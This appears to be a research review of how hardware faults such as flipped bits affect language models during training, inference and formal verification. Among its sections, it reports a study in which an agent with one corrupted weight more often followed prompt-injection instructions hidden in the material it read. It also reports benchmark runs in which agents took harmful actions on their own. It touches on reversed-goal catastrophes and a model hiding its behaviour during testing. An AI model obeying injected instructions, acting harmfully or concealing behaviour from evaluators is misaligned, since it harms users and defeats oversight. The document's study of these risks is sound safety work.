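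The timing of errors matters too. With the highest learning rate, the defective servers did almost no damage when they took over from a healthy one after 2,000 steps. In the early steps, the learning rate is still rising and small changes have large effects. *LLM-PRISM*, described below, also found more damage from earlier faults. A late error can still ruin a model, as it did the question-answering model, because there is little time left to recover.

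Training a larger model can expose hardware defects that a smaller model doesn't. One server computed everything correctly for the default model but produced NaNs for a model with wider layers. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't help, because the gradients had already grown too large, and training diverged after 1,500 steps. A successful small run is therefore weak evidence that the same machines will train a larger model correctly.

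Pei and colleagues also tried limiting each gradient entry separately. A fixed limit prevented divergence only when it was very tight, and a limit that tight raised the loss on healthy hardware from 2.613 to 2.671. A better method compares each entry with its own history and reduces it if *g*²/*v* exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 100, no entry can exceed ten times its recent typical size, and the loss on the worst server was 0.83 per cent higher than on the healthy one. No limit prevented the NaNs when training the wider model.

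### Experiments with injected faults

Defective machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose when they fail. Fault injection lets researchers choose when errors occur, but the results depend on how realistic the artificial errors are.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU while training LLaMA-type models. Over 1,000 steps with the smallest model, only flips in exponent bits raised the loss measurably. Faults in the forward pass usually had little lasting effect on it, while faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to values between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. The frequency of faults mattered a great deal:

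| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

To limit the damage, they built a detector that looks for a sudden jump in the size of the optimiser's changes to the weights and then repeats the step. They tested it over 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps:

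| Model size | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Checking for faults slowed training by roughly 1 per cent. But the researchers chose the most damaging kinds of fault and switched off the faults whenever a step was repeated, which real defective hardware wouldn't do. They describe their fault rates as a stress test.

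In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues used more realistic errors. They simulated defects in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 patterns of corruption, and replayed them on one of 16 GPUs while training two sizes of GPT-2. They made 7,664 complete training runs. A model counted as unchanged if its perplexity was within 1 per cent of the fault-free value of 28.54, since healthy runs vary by about that much. For the smaller model, the outcomes depended on the number format:

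| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

For safety, a crash may be preferable to a run that finishes with a damaged model, because a crash alerts engineers to the problem. By that standard, the 8-bit format did best, though it crashed most often. In float16, with a defect at every step, the median perplexity was still 28.58, but in the worst 5 per cent of runs it was 192 or more.

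Faults in up to 1 per cent of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but faults in 5 per cent or more did damage. Google's median defective accelerator makes an error about every 1,100 hours. If a training step takes ten seconds, that is one error in about 400,000 steps, so a typical defective chip would probably do little harm to a model's overall quality. A few chips fail far more often. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers started the same job ten times from the same checkpoint on a ByteDance cluster, and the loss spiked in at least six of the runs, at a different step each time.

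The two injection studies differ on how much damage faults in the forward pass do. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in forward results and in the backward signal did the most damage, while faults in finished weight gradients did little. They explain this partly by averaging, which dilutes a wrong weight gradient among the copies. But the copies also average gradients that contain errors from the forward pass, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more that forward errors reach many weights, while an error in a finished gradient stays where it is. Forward faults looked mild in the study by Altenbernd and colleagues, perhaps because they flipped the same bit in a narrow part of one GPU.

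### Errors that fade and errors that last

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: the effect of a forward error depends on which operation it strikes. They trained two small language models in runs of about 800 and 950 steps respectively, corrupting the output of one operation at a time during 1 per cent of the steps. For each operation, they recorded the largest rise in the loss during training and the rise remaining at the end, and compared both with the differences between healthy runs.

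Errors in the values, the information that words supply to one another in attention, caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the layers that process each word separately had the same effect. Errors in the queries and keys, which a model compares to decide how strongly each word draws on the others, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

The structure of attention helps explain why. Softmax turns the comparison of queries and keys into weights that add up to 1, even if a query is badly wrong. The output then mixes information from the wrong words but still has a normal size, so it doesn't look suspicious. The gradients, however, adjust the model as if those had been the right words to attend to. Xia and colleagues argue that this puts training on a different course. Their runs were short, so an effect that lasted to the end of them might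 still have faded over a full training run.

These results cast doubt on detectors that look for sudden jumps. Xia and colleagues tested the detector from Altenbernd's team on two models, with 813 injected faults per run. It prevented most of the damage when each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, but removed only about 40 per cent of the final rise in the loss when each fault corrupted ten. Xia and colleagues instead compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results. This works better for one-off errors than for consistent defects.

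In the backward pass, the location of the error mattered less than the size of the gradients. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponent bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has an exponent field of 107, or 01101011, in bfloat16. Flipping the bit with place value 16 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent field is 122, or 01111010, and flipping the same bit divides the gradient by 65,536. The error now almost removes one chip's contribution to the average instead of making it far outweigh the others. Scaling leaves the top bit at 0, so flipping that bit still produces a huge number.

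With all these protections, the loss of a model with about one billion weights stayed close to that of a fault-free run. The protections slowed training by 1.65 per cent for this model and by 6.76 per cent for a smaller one.

### What this means for trained safety properties

These studies measured loss, perplexity, changes in the weights, and accuracy on ordinary questions, but none measured refusal, honesty or any other safety behaviour in a model trained on faulty hardware. The GPT-2 models were too small and too lightly trained to test refusal meaningfully. Any conclusion about safety therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

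Some of that evidence is reassuring, because most of the defective servers changed a model's answers no more than a new seed did, and developers already accept that every training run ends with somewhat different weights. Random errors also have no tendency to weaken refusals in particular. Developers usually train models to refuse in a comparatively short phase after pretraining, so most hardware errors will occur before that phase begins. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a safety training run of 100,000 GPU-hours would have about a 5 per cent chance of an incident. But an error in this phase has less time to fade, as with the model that failed every question after a late spike.

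The loss is a poor guide to whether safety behaviour has survived, because it averages over all the words a model predicts. Suppose one predicted word in 10,000 decides whether the model refuses, and corruption raises the loss on those words by 1, cutting the right word's probability to about a third of its former value. The average loss would rise by only 0.0001. In one of Xia and colleagues' models, the final losses of healthy runs differed by up to 0.00046, so nobody would notice the change.

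Tyagi and colleagues saw a milder version of this with ordinary abilities. They gave their larger GPT-2 models a reading test based on children's books and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Some models scored lower on both even though their perplexity had stayed near normal. Small models' scores can also vary between healthy runs, but the result is a reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

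Safety behaviour might be more fragile than reading ability if it depends on fewer parts of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests and found that the method changes how the model computes a refusal. Every method had at least one drawback: refusal depended on a few fragile components, general ability fell, or refusal was not easy to correct. The study involved no hardware faults, so it only suggests where damage could matter most.

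### Testing the finished weights

There is a strong argument that corruption during training adds little risk as long as developers test the result. Training affects the finished model only through its weights, which evaluators test directly. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse will fail a refusal test, whether the cause was a faulty GPU, bad data or an unlucky seed. The developer can withhold the model without knowing the cause, then return to an earlier checkpoint or repeat the safety training.

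The argument works well for large and general damage. Even a brief evaluation would have caught the model that got every question wrong. The argument also works for subtler damage to any behaviour that the tests measure directly. However, it depends on evaluators running the tests on healthy hardware, since Deutsch and colleagues' AlexNet looked normal only on the faulty chip it was trained on. It also doesn't cover faults that occur after evaluation.

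Larger tests can rule out lower failure rates. If a model refuses all of 10,000 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures per million similar requests, at 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to a model trained on perfect hardware, so corruption doesn't weaken the test itself.

Corruption weakens other evidence that developers use to fill the gaps between tests. They may have tested an earlier checkpoint more thoroughly, or studied a smaller model trained in the same way, and expect the final model to behave similarly. An undetected fault in between makes that expectation less reliable. Differences in random seed already limit such inferences, even when average scores are close. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, two healthy training runs with different seeds gave different answers to 57 per cent of a set of mathematics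 questions, although their accuracy was 37.2 and 38.8 per cent. Both models got most of these difficult questions wrong, and models may agree much more often on whether to refuse a harmful request.

Repairing a corrupted model can make its safety tests less informative. Suppose the model fails 50 of 1,000 tests and the developer trains it further on those 50 cases until it passes. The test results no longer represent the model's untested behaviour, which may still have similar damage. Returning to a checkpoint from before the fault avoids this problem, if engineers know when the fault began.

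## What random faults do to a deployed model's safety behaviour

Safety tests give evidence about the weights that the evaluators ran. If a fault changes one of those weights after deployment, the running model differs from the tested one, and repeating the tests on the developer's own copy won't reveal the difference. Such damage may reach users without any further test, whereas a model damaged during training is at least evaluated before release.

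### A weight that stays wrong

A corrupted weight stays in use until somebody reloads the model, and the chip reads it again for every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates. If a copy of the model answers one request a second and runs for 30 days between reloads, a weight corrupted on the first day can affect about 2.6 million answers.

A fault in one copy of a model will barely change the average figures for the whole service. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each of which complies with 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, and a fault raises that rate to 10 per cent in one copy. The rate across the service rises to only about 0.11 per cent.

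Error-correcting codes make this kind of corruption much rarer, but they can miss three flipped bits in one word. They also don't help if a defective circuit alters the number while the software loads or converts it. The fleet studies described earlier covered training, so they don't show how often deployed models run with corrupted weights.

An operator who has the original file can compare checksums and reload the weights. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) describes a method that finds the damaged part of a model by comparing its internal values with those of a clean copy, and another that needs no clean copy. Both allow some repair without further training.

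### How one error spreads

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults into open-weight models, most of which had seven or eight billion weights. They injected one fault per answer, flipping either one or two bits in a computed result or two bits in a stored weight.

Corrupted weights did more harm than errors in computed results. Suppose a layer receives two tokens, represented by the rows of X, and multiplies them by its weights W:

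X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

If a layer multiplies the input X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], which has one row per token, by the weight matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the output equals X. If a fault changes the top right weight from 0 to 10, the output becomes [[1, 12], [3, 34]]. Both tokens now have a wrong second entry, and the next layer uses that entry in everything it computes. If the fault instead changes the computed 2 in the first row of the output, only the first token is wrong. The model then rescales each token's values to a standard size, which often limits the error.

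Accuracy and similar scores fell by 2.28 per cent on average, relative to fault-free runs. The largest fall was 13.09 per cent, when Qwen2.5-7B solved school mathematics problems with a corrupted weight. Some failed answers were distorted, with repeated or meaningless words, while others read normally but contained a mistake. In one, a plus sign in the model's working became a minus, and the final answer was wrong. Wrong answers that read normally outnumbered distorted ones, except when Qwen2.5-7B had a corrupted weight.

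On the mathematics problems, corrupted weights distorted 13.28 per cent of outputs, while errors in computed results distorted about 1 per cent. Two random flips among 16 bits have a 12.5 per cent chance of including the top exponent bit, so the first figure is close to what would be expected if that bit caused nearly all the distortion. Sun and colleagues found that bit to be the most damaging, and flips confined to the fraction never distorted an output.

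Number format affected resilience more than model size did. Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights were about equally resilient, but 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model with seven billion weights kept nearly all their accuracy, because flipping a bit in a small integer can't produce a number as large as 10³⁸. Defective circuits flip exponent bits less often than random injection does, so experiments on bfloat16 models probably produce too many collapses and too few plausible mistakes compared with real faults.

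Many large models send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts. In one such model, corrupting weights in the routing step, but not in the experts themselves, changed which experts were chosen in 78.6 per cent of trials. The output text also changed in 47.4 per cent of those trials. Translation scores fell by only about 2 per cent, so most of the changes did little harm to the meaning.

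Scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids false or misleading statements, changed by just 0.04 per cent on average, less than on any other test. This is weak evidence that faults leave honesty intact, partly because rises under some faults offset falls under others. The model also only had to choose among given answers, and a small error in how it rates them rarely changes its choice. When models wrote their own answers, performance fell by 3.2 per cent, compared with 1.65 per cent on multiple-choice tests, because each wrong word becomes part of the input for the next. Refusals are written answers too, so the written tests are a better guide to how faults affect them.

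Reasoning step by step gave models a chance to correct themselves. An error in a computed result during this reasoning hardly changed final accuracy. A corrupted weight reduced accuracy by about a tenth even with reasoning, because the model was still using that weight when it wrote its final answer.

### Crashes and the sign bit

Changing a weight can spoil a model's answers but will rarely crash the program, so experiments that only change weights miss this important outcome. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use. These registers hold memory addresses as well as numbers. The team tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights.

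A single bit flip left the output correct in roughly 70 to 85 per cent of runs. Most of the other runs crashed or hung, and more than 90 per cent of those failures came from illegal memory accesses. With eight flips, over 75 per cent of runs failed in some way. Crashes increased faster than silent errors, probably because many runs crashed before they could return a wrong answer.

The rate of silent errors depended heavily on which bit flipped. For most bit positions that Chai and colleagues tested, about 1 per cent of flips or fewer produced a silent error, but for the top exponent bit the rate was 23.4 per cent in GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent in Llama 3.2. Flipping the sign bit did far less harm because later steps often masked the change. Errors in the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, were the most likely to alter the answer.

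Sun and colleagues found that mathematics was the most fragile task, while Chai and colleagues found it among the more robust. Sun and colleagues' ranking is more trustworthy because they used 100 questions per test, whereas Chai and colleagues measured accuracy on single questions that a model already answered reliably.

### Fluent mistakes and gibberish

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the share of wrong bits in a model's weights from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. They gave the damaged models competition mathematics and programming problems, and sorted the failures into four types: producing nonsense tokens, drifting between languages such as English and Chinese, writing fluent text with faulty logic, and stopping too early.

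At the lowest error rates, most failures were fluent answers with faulty logic. In mathematics, mixed languages and unfinished answers became more common as the error rate rose, and most failures were nonsense at the highest rates. In programming, most failures were faulty logic up to an error rate of one wrong bit in a billion, and above that rate every failure was nonsense.

A rough calculation explains much of this pattern. A model with seven billion weights in a 16-bit format has 112 billion bits, and seven billion of them are top exponent bits:

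| Share of wrong bits | Expected flips | Chance that at least one hits a top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.11 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1.1 | 7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 11 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 112 | 99.9% |

When fewer than one bit in ten billion is wrong, the bit flips will usually miss the top exponent bits and change a few weights moderately. At around one in a billion, some weights will almost certainly become enormous, and the model's text becomes incoherent.

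The evidence is weaker at the lowest error rate, where about nine in ten runs of a model this size would have had no flipped bits. Small models often make logical mistakes on competition problems without any fault, so many of the fluent failures may have had nothing to do with hardware. Wen and colleagues averaged ten trials per setting, too few to separate failures caused by flipped bits from ordinary mistakes. Their result for higher error rates is more reliable, because fault-free models seldom produce pure nonsense.

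A fault that makes a model produce gibberish is in some respects safer than one that would leave it competent but change its behaviour. The user can see that something is wrong, and a model that can't form a sentence can't give anyone usable instructions for causing harm.

### Agents with a corrupted weight

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account or a banking program, reads the results and decides what to do next. A wrong output can therefore lead to a wrong action, but the agent may notice the mistake and correct it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, with a fault in more than 4,300 of the runs.

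For each faulty run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, and the model used that weight until the run ended. The tools and the rest of the software worked normally. Sun and colleagues had also used two-bit faults, as had *Not All Errors Are Equal*, to represent memory errors that error-correcting codes cannot repair. The usual codes do report such errors, so the experiments show what a silently corrupted weight would do but give little evidence of how often one occurs.

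The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and some tests used Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1-30B. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model turns instructions into commands for home devices. AgentDojo gives the model tasks that involve tools and adds an attacker's instructions to some of the material it reads. Agentic Misalignment places the model in situations where it has to make an important decision alone and may choose a harmful action.

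Only AgentDojo gave agents several turns, and so a chance to recover. One common failure was a token storm, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its length limit. This happened in 11.3 per cent of faulty runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 4.8 per cent with Granite and 1.3 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B. The highest figure is again close to the 12.5 per cent chance of flipping the top exponent bit. The lower figures suggest that some models often survive such a flip. No agent recovered from a token storm, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

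Agents recovered more often from malformed tool calls, which don't match the tool's required format. Some agents noticed the change they wanted had not happened and tried again. Others compared their call with the tool's description and corrected it. After a malformed call, the two Qwen models completed the task about a quarter of the time, and Granite did so 3.3 per cent of the time.

Rubey and colleagues report a malformed-call rate of 61.4 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, but describe it in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of tool calls. It can hardly be a share of runs, because if 61.4 per cent of runs contained a malformed call and 25.9 per cent of those succeeded, at most 54.5 per cent of all runs could have succeeded, but 57.0 per cent did. Faults probably didn't cause most of the malformed calls, since the same model completed only 51.0 per cent of tasks without any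 fault. In many cases, the agent may have been recovering from an ordinary mistake.

Across the three benchmarks, faults increased the average number of output tokens by 38.0 per cent. Runs with token storms produced 96.0 per cent of the extra tokens, and no agent recovered from a token storm. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from failed runs, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery. The median number of output tokens rose much less, by between 3.8 and 16.6 per cent depending on the benchmark. In HomeBench, the average output grew from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens, while the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent.

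A few faults led the agent to take wrong actions that a check on the output's format would have accepted. In one case it misinterpreted a number, in another it changed a transaction without justification, and in a third it escalated a problem to the wrong place.

### Resistance to prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The AgentDojo benchmark measures how often the agent follows them. Rubey and colleagues compared clean and faulty runs of the same task, and included only pairs in which the agent read the hidden instructions and still completed the user's task. Otherwise, faults that made the agent produce gibberish could have looked protective, because they would also have stopped it from following the hidden instructions.

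| Model | Successful attacks, clean | Successful attacks, faulty | Harmful actions, clean | Harmful actions, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

On average, faults hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. But each run had a different fault, so a small average change doesn't rule out a dangerous one. If one fault in 50 raised attack success by 12 percentage points and the rest did nothing, the average would rise by only 0.24 points.

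Rubey and colleagues found a fault of roughly that size. They took a random fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to follow hidden instructions, and ran all the AgentDojo samples with the same corrupted weight. Attack success rose from 31 to 43 per cent overall, and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58 per cent of the users' tasks, compared with 56 per cent before, so an operator who checked only task completion would have found nothing wrong.

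The overall increase could be due to chance. The whole-number percentages would fit 100 samples, and at that size chance alone would produce a gap as large as 31 successes against 43 about 8 per cent of the time. Comparing the results sample by sample would be a more sensitive test. The Slack result is harder to attribute to chance, although Rubey and colleagues don't report how many samples it includes. Together, the results make it likely that one wrong weight can weaken an agent's resistance to attack and leave its skills intact. They can't show how common such weights are, because the researchers replayed only one fault and chose it for the failure it had caused.

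Liu and Chen note that researchers generally expect faults chosen by an attacker to do far more damage than random ones. None of these rates therefore applies to a deliberate attack.

### Did the faults cause more harmful actions?

The samples are probably too small to support the more alarming-looking rise in harmful actions in Qwen3.6-27B, from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent. All the clean percentages in Agentic Misalignment are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests 18 runs for each. For example, 33.3 per cent is 6 out of 18 and 5.6 per cent is 1 out of 18. An automated classifier's separate verdicts on the clean Qwen runs, 38.9 and 11.1 per cent, are 7 and 2 out of 18. The faulty percentages fit 89 or 90 runs, and 42.2 per cent is 38 out of 90.

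If those are the true counts, the difference of 8.9 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −15 to +33 points. Two more harmful actions in the clean runs would have raised the clean rate to 44.4 per cent, above the faulty rate. The falls in the other two models are even weaker evidence, since each clean rate would then come from a single harmful run.

Rubey and colleagues don't state the counts, and a larger number of clean runs could also have produced these fractions. Even then, the difference could be due to chance. If the true clean rate were exactly one third, 90 runs at that rate would contain 38 or more harmful actions about one time in 20, and this was the largest change among three models. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 460 clean and 460 faulty runs, though comparing the runs scenario by scenario might reduce that number.

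The task scores also indicate how much the results vary by chance. Qwen3.8-27B completed 6 percentage points more of the AgentDojo tasks with faults than without. Random damage is unlikely to improve a model that much, so a change of 8.9 points in a smaller sample is weak evidence of harm. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

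### Could one flipped bit reverse an AI's goals?

An older argument in AI safety concerns a much worse outcome. It involves a hypothetical AI that always chooses the action with the highest U, where U is a formula for how good any outcome is by human standards. The formula has to cover terrible outcomes so that the AI can avoid them. A floating-point number stores its sign in a single bit. If a fault reverses the sign of U, the AI maximises −U and seeks out the outcomes that people would most want to prevent.

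Alignment writers call an outcome worse than human extinction a hyperexistential catastrophe. They recommend making an AI's design so different from any that would cause such a catastrophe that no small error could turn it into one of them.

One apparent remedy is a decoy. Let V stand for human values, and let W give an enormous negative value to some harmless event, such as the appearance of a particular string of characters on a piece of paper. The AI maximises V + W. With some invented values, the effect of a reversed sign is:

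| Outcome | V | W | V + W | −(V + W) | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting torment | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| World full of the paper | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

If a fault reverses the whole sum, the AI fills the world with paper, which kills everyone but is no worse than extinction. If the fault reverses only V, the AI chooses torment, and the decoy gives no protection. An AI that can design its own successor might also remove the decoy, because the formula is the main reason the string would appear on paper.

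A more thorough solution is to avoid giving the AI a complete account of human values. An AI built for limited tasks could avoid side effects in general without a description of what people would consider worse than death. If a fault then reversed a sign, the AI would fail, perhaps disastrously, but it would not try to torment people.

### OpenAI's reversed reward

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a sign error of this kind that happened in software. OpenAI was training a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. The training program rewarded the model for text with high predicted ratings and penalised it for moving too far from ordinary language.

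A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the penalty, so the model's language stayed natural. OpenAI had told its human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

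The incident prompted a debate on the forum LessWrong, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether a similar error in an advanced AI could be catastrophic. One participant replied that everything else about the AI, including its description of human values, would have to be nearly perfect for that to happen. Another argued that developers would notice the error and switch the system off. This participant expected that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would usually fail to learn at all, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million.

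Others weren't convinced. They pointed out that a major AI company had already made this mistake, that developers might be negligent, and that a future AI might learn faster than expected. One participant lowered an initial estimate of about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 but still considered the risk too high for such a bad outcome.

The estimate of less than one in a million doesn't fit current practice very well, because developers first train language models on large amounts of text and apply rewards afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A model that receives a reversed reward therefore already has many skills. The argument that developers would notice is stronger, because a model that responds to every request in the worst way it can would fail even a brief test, unless it had learned to hide its behaviour during testing.

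In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, someone also asked whether the reversal could happen after training. The GPT-2 incident offers little support for that possibility. The wrong sign shaped the model because the model learned from one example after another with the sign reversed. A deployed language model normally runs without its training reward, so a fault has no reward sign to reverse.

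A hardware fault during training would have to flip one of very few bits to have the same effect. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory stores 640 billion bits. Even if the program contained 1,000 bits that could each reverse the reward permanently, a random flip would have a 1 in 640 million chance of hitting one of them. A sign error in a single calculation is more likely, but it would affect only one example or group of examples.

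### Where an AI keeps its goals

If an AI stored its goals in a separate file, where a single bit flip could conceivably reverse them, operators could easily protect them in storage. They could keep many copies with error-correcting codes and compare them regularly, so that no plausible number of random flips would change the goals.

Storing an AI's goals redundantly doesn't protect the calculations that use them. A faulty circuit could still reverse a sign after reading a correct file. A single reversal would spoil one decision. A defect that reversed signs repeatedly would probably also corrupt the AI's other calculations and make it less capable. The AI might also use the same mechanism to judge both its final goals and the steps towards them. Reversing that mechanism would make it avoid useful steps, such as gathering information, as well as good outcomes.

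A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests or tell the truth comes from the combined effect of many weights, not from a separate file of goals. If one output of a layer is the sum of 4,096 products of similar size with random signs, the sum will typically be about √4,096 = 64 times as large as a single product. Reversing the sign of one weight changes the sum by twice that weight's product, or about 3 per cent, and the layer has thousands of other outputs. The weak effect of sign flips in the experiments by Chai and colleagues is consistent with this.

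Some behaviours may depend on fewer weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that refusal can rely on a few fragile components, and the fault that Rubey and colleagues replayed changed only one weight. The agent with that fault followed attackers more often but still worked for its user. Its task score rose slightly, whereas it should have collapsed if the agent's goals had been reversed. A random fault can plausibly weaken a safeguard, but reversing a whole set of behaviours would require coordinated changes to many weights.

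Rubey and colleagues describe no outcome that resembles a reversal of goals, though they weren't looking for one. Even if none occurred in 4,300 faulty runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.07 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The way these models store behaviour is stronger evidence against a single bit flip reversing a model's goals.

Some deployed systems use an explicit score to choose among outputs. A program might generate 16 draft answers with a model and pick the one that a second network scores highest. If a persistent fault reversed the scores, the program would pick the worst draft every time. The drafts would still come from the trained model, so the worst would usually be poor and only rarely dangerous.

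## What formal verification assures when the hardware can err

Some researchers want AI safety to rest on formal proofs, because tests and fault injection only sample the ways a system might behave. How much a proof assures depends on what it assumes about the hardware.

### What a proof covers

seL4 is a well-known verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. For some configurations, the seL4 project has since proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users of those configurations no longer have to trust the compiler. The project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated", which may differ from what the author meant.

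Formal verification still relies on an assumption about hardware, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states in a form that applies to almost any verified program. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, must not have been tampered with, and must run within its operating conditions. If the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply". Even a chip kept within its rated voltage and temperature may not meet this assumption, because a worn chip can fail under conditions in which it used to work.

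seL4's proof also assumes that no device misbehaves when it reads or writes the server's memory directly, for example by overwriting the kernel. Accelerators in AI servers normally have such access. seL4 requires a verified driver for these devices, but verifying the driver can't rule out a defective circuit that produces a wrong address. Chai and colleagues examined 200 silent errors from their fault injections and traced 11 per cent to wrong addresses, including a correct value that the GPU wrote to the wrong place. They studied programs running on the GPU, so the result only suggests what could happen to the server's own memory. Many servers have a unit that limits which addresses a device can reach, but the guarantee then depends on that unit working.

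### A proof about two weights

For a neural network, verification usually means proving a limit on the output for a whole region of inputs. Take a network with only two weights,

y = 0.5a − 0.25b,

where a and b can be any numbers between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 0.5, and the second between −0.25 and 0. Therefore y lies between −0.25 and 0.5, which proves that "y is at most 1" for every allowed input. Many verifiers carry ranges like these through a real network layer by layer. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so a verifier may fail to prove something true. It is called sound if everything it does prove is true.

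Now suppose the computer stores the weights 0.5 and −0.25 in bfloat16 and one bit flips:

| Flipped bit | Range of y | Is y at most 1? |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.25 to 0.5 | yes |
| sign of −0.25 | 0 to 0.75 | yes |
| top exponent bit of −0.25 | about −8.5 × 10³⁷ to 0.5 | yes |
| top exponent bit of 0.5 | −0.25 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | no |

Of the 32 bits in the two weights, only the top exponent bit of 0.5 can break the property if flipped. However, an output of −8.5 × 10³⁷ satisfies "y is at most 1" but is useless. If the property were "y is between −1 and 1", two of the 32 possible flips would break it.

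The output can also be wrong when the weights are intact. A defective circuit might multiply 0.5 by 1 and return 3, and no analysis of flipped weights would cover that error.

### Rounding on healthy chips

A proof can be wrong about a machine that has no fault at all. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, which have unlimited digits, while chips round every result. In exact arithmetic,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1.

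In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a healthy chip that evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right returns 0. The exact value is 1, so a proof that the formula gives at least 0.5 would be correct, but it would not hold for the chip's output.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that rounding errors can invalidate guarantees verified for image classifiers. They used the verifier MIPVerify to certify that no sufficiently small change to an image could alter the network's answer. They then found changes within the certified limit that did alter it, for each of five standard ways of running the network on CPUs and GPUs. The certified images were at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so rounding alone could change the answer. The five programs also rounded differently, so a certificate could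 hold for one and fail for another.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. Every verifier they tested gave wrong guarantees about how these networks would behave in use. There is therefore no general limit on how far a running network can depart from its mathematical description. But they designed these networks to mislead a verifier, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary network departs far enough to matter.

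More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. A GPU may also add numbers in a different order from run to run. Szász and colleagues therefore argue that a verifier has to cover every result the machine could return, which takes much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a more promising route. Jia and Rinard likewise suggest networks with integer weights and values.

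Engineers who can bound the rounding error can allow for it by proving a stricter limit than they need. In the two-weight example, y stays at least 0.5 below its limit, and rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by less than 1 per cent. A margin like this does not protect against a flipped exponent bit, because no useful limit would permit a value of 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### Proofs that allow for faults

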